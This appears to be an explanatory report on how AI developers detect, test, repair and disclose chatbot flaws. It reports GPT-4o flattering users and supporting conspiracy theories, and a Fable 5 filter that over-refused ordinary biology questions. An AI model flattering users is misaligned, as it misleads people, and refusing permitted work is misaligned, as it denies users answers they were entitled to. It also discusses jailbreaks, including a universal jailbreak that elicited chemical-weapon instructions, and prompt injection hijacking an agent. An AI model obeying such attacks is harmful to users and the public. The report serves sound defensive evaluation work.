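An analysis of 137,154 posts from three years found that posts about therapy and emotional attachment began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The 2,253 posts about therapy came from 2,052 people, so a few enthusiasts can't explain the trend. An alarm based on the therapy posts would have gone off as early as 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

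But the alarm signalled a change in use, not necessarily harm. About 20% of the therapy posts described ChatGPT's positive effect on the writer. The researchers also chose in hindsight which categories to monitor. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alarm at about the same time, and few people would have seen that as a warning. The researchers don't claim that GPT-4o caused the rise, since OpenAI introduced other features in the same period, including memory.

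Complaints about delusions became prominent in spring 2025, and Dai and colleagues compare two sets of them. OpenAI withdrew its late-April update to GPT-4o within days of posts on X about the model's flattery and support for conspiracy theories. Meanwhile, Reddit users were describing relatives with "spiritual delusions", often after weeks of conversations, so the update couldn't be the whole cause. National magazines covered the Reddit accounts, but the researchers found no comparable public response from OpenAI.

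They suggest that likes and reposts on X gave a rough count of how many people had the same problem, while the Reddit accounts remained individual stories. This is plausible, but their other explanation is simpler and probably more important. OpenAI could solve much of the flattery problem by restoring the previous model, but it had no similar fix for delusions that developed over a long time.

Some people complained about AI tools to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Gizmodo requested a year of complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. Some concerned subscriptions or fake ChatGPT websites. Others blamed bad advice from ChatGPT for a sick puppy and burned skin, and several described mental health crises. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers about 200 complaints against several companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.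 The two totals come from different requests, so comparing them doesn't show whether complaints increased.

These complaints showed that people were blaming chatbots for serious psychological harm and gave investigators cases to follow up, but they couldn't establish how common the harm was. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so 93 complaints could reflect a very rare problem or a common one that hardly anyone reports to the FTC.

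The complaints also couldn't show whether a chatbot caused a delusion, made it worse or attracted someone who was already becoming ill. Dated transcripts would help because they could show whether the user or the chatbot first expressed the belief. An investigator would still need to know what the person's health was like before the conversations began.

The popular label "AI psychosis" makes counting cases harder. Gizmodo included the bromide poisoning in an article on the subject, but that man became psychotic because he had poisoned himself, not because a chatbot had encouraged a delusion. A programme that counted both kinds of case under one heading might conclude that it had a single growing problem, but training the chatbot to flatter people less would not help someone who asks it about salt.

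### From a signal to a controlled test

In the invented dose example, staff should first read the 60 reports and remove duplicates. If one person sent 20 of them, counting those 20 as one leaves 41 of 1,981 reports, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 2, which would still justify a test.

Staff could then write 1,000 dosing questions with known answers, covering the drugs in the reports and some others. They would put each question to the old and new versions under the same settings, and pharmacists would mark the answers without knowing which version produced them. If the new version made 24 dangerous mistakes and the old one made 8, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The company would also have failure rates, which it could not get from the reports.

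If the counts were 8 and 7, the new version's users might just be asking more medical questions. The test could also have missed an error, such as one that appears only in long conversations. Before closing the case, staff should rerun some of the reporters' conversations, with permission.

Slow psychological harm is harder to test because no single answer is wrong. A company could script a simulated user who becomes increasingly convinced that he has a secret mission, and compare how often each version of its chatbot challenges him over 50 messages. This would measure the chatbot's behaviour but not its effect on people. A trial that randomly assigned volunteers to different versions for several weeks would be more convincing, and Dai and colleagues cite a randomised study of the psychological effects of extended chatbot use. But giving vulnerable people a version that the company suspects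 of encouraging delusions would be unethical, so for these harms the company may have to act on the reports and simulations alone.

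## Repairing failures and measuring the programme

Suppose the developer confirms the pharmacist's report. In a larger test, its chatbot wrongly recommends daily methotrexate in 36 of 300 conversations, or 12%. Staff must choose a repair, check that it works without causing new problems, and decide whom to tell.

### Choosing a repair

The company has four main options, which it can combine. The speeds below are rough and depend on the product.

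| Repair | Speed | Breadth | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks or replaces dangerous answers | Hours for a simple rule, weeks for a trained filter | Catches answers that resemble its examples, whatever the prompt | Blocks harmless answers that look similar |
| Changed instructions to the model | Hours | Applies to every conversation, but the model may not follow them | Can alter answers on other subjects |
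| Retraining | Weeks or months | Can correct wordings that nobody tested | Can cause new failures anywhere |
| Withdrawal of a feature or model | Minutes to a day | Stops the failure completely | Users lose everything else the product did |

The company could respond to the methotrexate error the same day by adding an instruction that tells the model arthritis patients take the drug weekly. Within a few days, it could build a filter for answers that recommend a daily dose, and it could correct the model in its next round of training. Refusing to give methotrexate doses for a weekend while engineers build the filter would be reasonable, but withdrawing the whole chatbot over one drug would be excessive.

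Repairs can be much quicker when ordinary code is part of the problem. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that combining conventional software vulnerabilities with an attack on the model could hijack an OpenAI agent about half the time. OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws within one business day. Fixing the software vulnerabilities was probably enough to stop the attack, even if the model itself remained just as vulnerable.

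A broad repair usually has more side effects. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all questions about biology, because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. The product passed blocked questions to a less capable model, which gave worse answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later rewrote the filter's rules, retrained it and checked that it still caught harmful requests. In the company's tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology questions.

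Starting with a broad filter and narrowing it later makes sense when a single failure could be catastrophic. It makes less sense for ordinary medical advice, because people who get no answer may also come to harm.

A narrow repair may block only the reported prompt. Google argues that fixing content problems takes long-term work, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave knows the subject well from running FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But they don't report how many harmless requests these methods also block, which often determines whether a company can use them.

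### Checking that the repair works

After the repair, staff run the same question in 300 new conversations and see no wrong doses. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 1%. If 2,000 people ask the question every month, wrong answers have probably fallen from about 240 a month to fewer than 20.

Just 24 safe answers in a row would be enough to show that the repair had done something, because such a run would be unlikely if the failure rate were still 12% (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.047). The other 276 trials help show that the rate has fallen far enough. For a mistake that could kill someone, 20 wrong answers a month may still be too many, and lowering the limit to two would take about 3,000 safe answers.

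Staff should also rerun the old version at the same time. If it now gives 300 safe answers too, something other than the repair has changed, such as the web pages the chatbot retrieves.

Staff should next test whether the same weakness survives in other wordings, since a filter that looks for "once a day" may miss a pill calendar with a tablet in every box. They should rerun the paraphrases from the original investigation, again counting the results for each one separately. If a paraphrase never fails in 50 runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is still about 6%.

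Testing 300 wordings chosen at random from real conversations, once each, would give a better estimate of the public's risk. If the model passed every trial, its average failure rate across users' wordings would probably be below 1%. The engineers who build the repair shouldn't see these wordings in advance, since they could easily fit the repair to them without meaning to. Staff should also ask about other drugs with unusual schedules, in case the model tends to assume that people take every tablet daily.

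The final test uses harmless requests. For methotrexate, these should include questions about a missed weekly dose and about the different schedules used for cancer. The most important would come from someone who has already taken the tablets daily by mistake, because a filter that refused to answer could do more damage than the original error.

Staff should put the same harmless questions to the old and new versions. The anonymous tester seconds0 gave 120 ordinary exam questions to both Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fable's filter blocked 43 of them, while Opus answered all 120. The filter blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology. This is a weak source, and 15 questions per subject is too few to show that the filter blocks school biology more often than virology. But the overall result fits Anthropic's description of the filter, and the comparison with Opus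 makes it unlikely that the questions were the problem.

The definition of a harmless request has to stay the same between tests. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the cybersecurity filters on the model's successor block 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of the improvement comes from a policy change that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities. Users benefit either way, but the figure doesn't show how much better the filters have become at telling safe requests from dangerous ones.

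Anthropic reported a 99% figure for its repair after Amazon's report on Fable 5. This is good evidence about Amazon's technique, but not about variations on it. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". An outside check is valuable, but Anthropic's summary doesn't include the number of attempts or failures in either test.

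### Keeping the case for later models

A repaired failure can return, because the next model will be trained differently and engineers may loosen a filter that blocks too many harmless questions. The company should therefore keep the prompts, paraphrases, harmless requests, settings and marking rules in a permanent test set and run it before every release.

Such a set needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose it contains 200 repaired cases, each with a remaining failure rate of 0.1%, and staff run 300 trials of each. On average, about 52 cases would fail at least once even though nothing had become worse. If staff treat a case as a relapse only after three failures, they can expect less than one false alarm per release and would still have a 94% chance of catching a case whose failure rate had risen to 2%. For potentially fatal answers, someone should still read every failure.

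Developers may also be tempted to train on the test set, which would make the model perform better on the test than in ordinary use. Withholding some paraphrases of the test prompts from the training team reduces this risk. Test cases for biological jailbreaks need tighter access controls than those about drug doses, because a permanent collection of working attacks would be a target for theft.

### Disclosing a flaw without a complete repair

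*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that the coordinated disclosure used in software security needs changes before it can work for models. People expect a model to make some mistakes, so one failure may prove little. For example, a single spam e-mail getting past a filter matters much less than an easy way of getting any spam past it. Companies also change models without telling users the version, so after a repair outsiders may be unable to show that the problem existed.

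Cattell and colleagues propose four additions:

- The developer documents what the model is for and what it isn't for, and people judge reports against that document.
- The scope can grow when many people use the model in a way that the developer didn't foresee.
- An independent panel settles disputes.
- Software helps to reproduce and verify reports.

The panel would address a real problem, since a company can reject a valid report by claiming that its model is still within normal error rates, and nobody outside the company can check that claim. Relying on the documentation is riskier because the developer writes it. Read strictly, the terms that OpenAI cited after the bromide case could exclude dangerous health advice from the definition of a flaw. The rule about unforeseen uses should bring that advice back under the definition, given how many people ask ChatGPT about their health, but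 only if someone other than the developer can apply the rule.

If a flaw has no complete repair, waiting for one before publishing can mean waiting forever. Secrecy also becomes less useful over time, as others may discover the flaw independently. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone else discovers a jailbreak, there is a 47% chance of this happening within six months. A publication deadline therefore makes sense even without a repair, as long as the company only has to publish a statement about the flaw, not the jailbreak method. The company could ask for an extension if it showed what it had tried and when it expected results.

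The right timetable depends on who can use the information:

| Flaw | When to tell the public | What to publish | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong methotrexate dose | Within days of confirming it | The error, the correct dose and the affected product | Patients' details |
| Prompt injection that hijacks an agent | Once the developer has limited the damage, or after 90 days | What the agent could do and which settings reduce the risk | The text of the attack while it still works |
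| Universal jailbreak for biological weapons | After a fixed period, with extensions for good reasons | The affected models, severity and results of later tests | Prompts and dangerous answers, possibly for good |

These periods are suggestions. The 90-day period matches OpenAI's target for allowing researchers to publish under its older Bugcrowd rules, which mainly concerned security flaws.

One case shows both the value and the limits of coordination. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked almost unchanged on many companies' chatbots. The centre notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond and X only 17.

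The note includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which replied after three weeks that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. The centre's entries for the other six read "unknown". The centre reports in its summary that various vendors changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but readers can't tell which vendors did so or how well the changes worked. Coordination got the news to seven competitors and set a publication date, which one researcher would have struggled to do alone, but it didn't produce a public record of the repairs.

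### When to warn other developers

When a developer confirms a severe flaw that probably affects other developers' models, it should warn them immediately, even if it hasn't repaired its own model yet. Their users are at risk in the meantime, and the repair may be a filter that they don't have. For a minor flaw, a monthly summary would be enough.

In its undated *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic argues that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and the measures that reduce them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement among its members to share information, and they want the members to publish how much they use it.

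Researchers who find a flaw that affects several organisations face conflicting rules. Anthropic's Responsible Disclosure Policy asks them to report it separately to each one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks also allows this and requires no non-disclosure agreement. But they say the agreements for Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological bounties don't clearly permit it, although those bounties cover some of the most dangerous findings. An explicit exception in these agreements would let researchers tell affected developers and governments about a jailbreak without making it public.

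Some warnings get no substantive response. Barton-Cooper says he e-mailed xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the jailbreak had elicited instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. This is his own account, and the company may have acted without telling him. Still, a finder in his position doesn't know whether to keep waiting. A coordinator with a published timetable could make that decision for him.

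### Measuring the programme

The number of reports is a poor measure of a programme, because it rises with publicity, spam and the number of users. The following measures are more useful, though each can mislead:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first answer | Median time until a person replies, and the time for the slowest tenth | Automatic replies make it look instant |
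| Time to repair | Time from receiving a report to verifying the repair, including open cases | Leaving out open cases hides the longest delays |
| Share of valid reports | Valid reports divided by all the reports that staff have judged | Rises if the rules become stricter or ordinary users give up |
| Share of known incidents first learned through the channel | Incidents that arrived there first, divided by all known incidents | Leaves out incidents that nobody noticed |
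| Variety of reporters | Share of valid reports by profession, language and country, from voluntary answers | People may decline to answer |
| Repeat failures | Share of repaired cases that fail again | Looks excellent if nobody retests |

Time to repair is especially easy to get wrong. Suppose a company receives ten valid reports and repairs four of them, after 5, 8, 12 and 20 days. The other six have been open for more than two months. The median for the repaired cases is ten days, but the median for all ten is more than two months.

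A large example comes from software security, where Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in other people's open-source software and publishes the results on a dashboard. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports may be recent, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. But an average repair time based only on the 629 would leave out nearly 4,500 vulnerabilities.

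The share of incidents that a company first learns of through its own reporting channel is probably the best single measure of whether the channel reaches the right people. If a company learns of 25 serious incidents in a year, 10 through its channel and 15 from journalists, doctors and lawsuits, the share is 40%. A company that learns of most incidents from the news has a problem even if it answers every report within an hour. OpenAI could have applied this measure to the bromide case, which became public through a medical journal.

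Developers publish some of these figures, but mostly for security flaws. OpenAI's page on Bugcrowd has shown the number of rewarded reports and the average payment, and Google has announced its total payments for reports about AI products. In the first days of OpenAI's security programme, the Bugcrowd page also showed that staff accepted or rejected reports within two hours on average, according to Fortune (2023).

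OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but these targets don't show whether they do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the public can't see how quickly developers respond to jailbreaks, and they want an independent body to publish the number, severity and repair time of jailbreaks for each model. That would be a considerable improvement, provided the body also counted unrepaired cases.

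### Estimating how many flaws remain

A company can estimate the number of undiscovered flaws by having two teams search separately and comparing what they find. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its own 30 findings imply a total of 100:

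estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain. With such small numbers the estimate is very rough, and a 95% interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130.

The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. When some are easier, the estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy ones and the large overlap suggests that little is left. Suppose the model really has 200 flaws, 40 easy and 160 hard:

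| | Easy flaws (40) | Hard flaws (160) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Second team | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Expected overlap | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

The teams' results are the same as before, so the estimate is still 100, but the true number is 200. The error will be worse if the teams read the same blog posts or use the same tools.

Other problems push the estimate up. If one team consists of pharmacists and the other of programmers, they may find few of the same flaws because they looked in different places. Staff may also fail to notice that two reports describe the same flaw, which is common with models. If they recognised only eight of the 12 shared flaws, the estimate would rise to 150. It is best to settle the rules on duplicates first and estimate each subject separately. Even then, a company should usually treat the result as a rough minimum and avoid announcing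 that exactly 42 flaws remain.

### When a bounty finds nothing

When a bounty produces no valid findings, how reassuring that is depends on how likely the participants were to find a qualifying flaw if one existed. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its filter has a universal jailbreak that skilled people could find. If its testers had a 70% chance of finding such a jailbreak and didn't, the probability that one exists falls to 23% (0.15 / 0.65). If they had a 10% chance, it falls only to 47%.

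Effort affects that chance a great deal. Anthropic's 2025 public demo would have looked unbeaten if it had closed two days early. Total hours can also mislead, since 1,000 people who each try for an hour may never get as far as one expert who succeeds after 50 hours. Such an expert may not take part if the reward is small or the non-disclosure agreement is strict.

Results also depend on the kind of test. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task in tests that made no specific attempt to evade them. But more than 1,000 hours of red teaming produced a handful of successful jailbreaks, according to SC Media. Both results can be accurate, but only the second is much use for judging how the safeguards perform against determined attackers. On 30 June, Anthropic reported that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, though the public had been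 able to use the model for only about three days before its suspension.

Because OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks and most bad answers, its small number of rewards is not evidence that ChatGPT rarely gives dangerous answers.

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". The company aims instead to make jailbreaks narrow or very difficult to find. If that is the aim, a bounty should measure how much effort a successful jailbreak takes. "No universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours by 60 experienced testers, with $50,000 on offer" is much more informative than "no universal jailbreak", provided the company also names the model version and filters.

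An organiser can measure the testers' skill by planting ten known weaknesses in a private copy of the system. If participants find nine of them and nothing else, the system probably has few other flaws of similar difficulty. If they find only two, the organiser needs better testers or a longer contest. The planted weaknesses should range from easy to very hard, because participants who find nine easy ones could still miss a flaw that takes an expert 50 hours to find.
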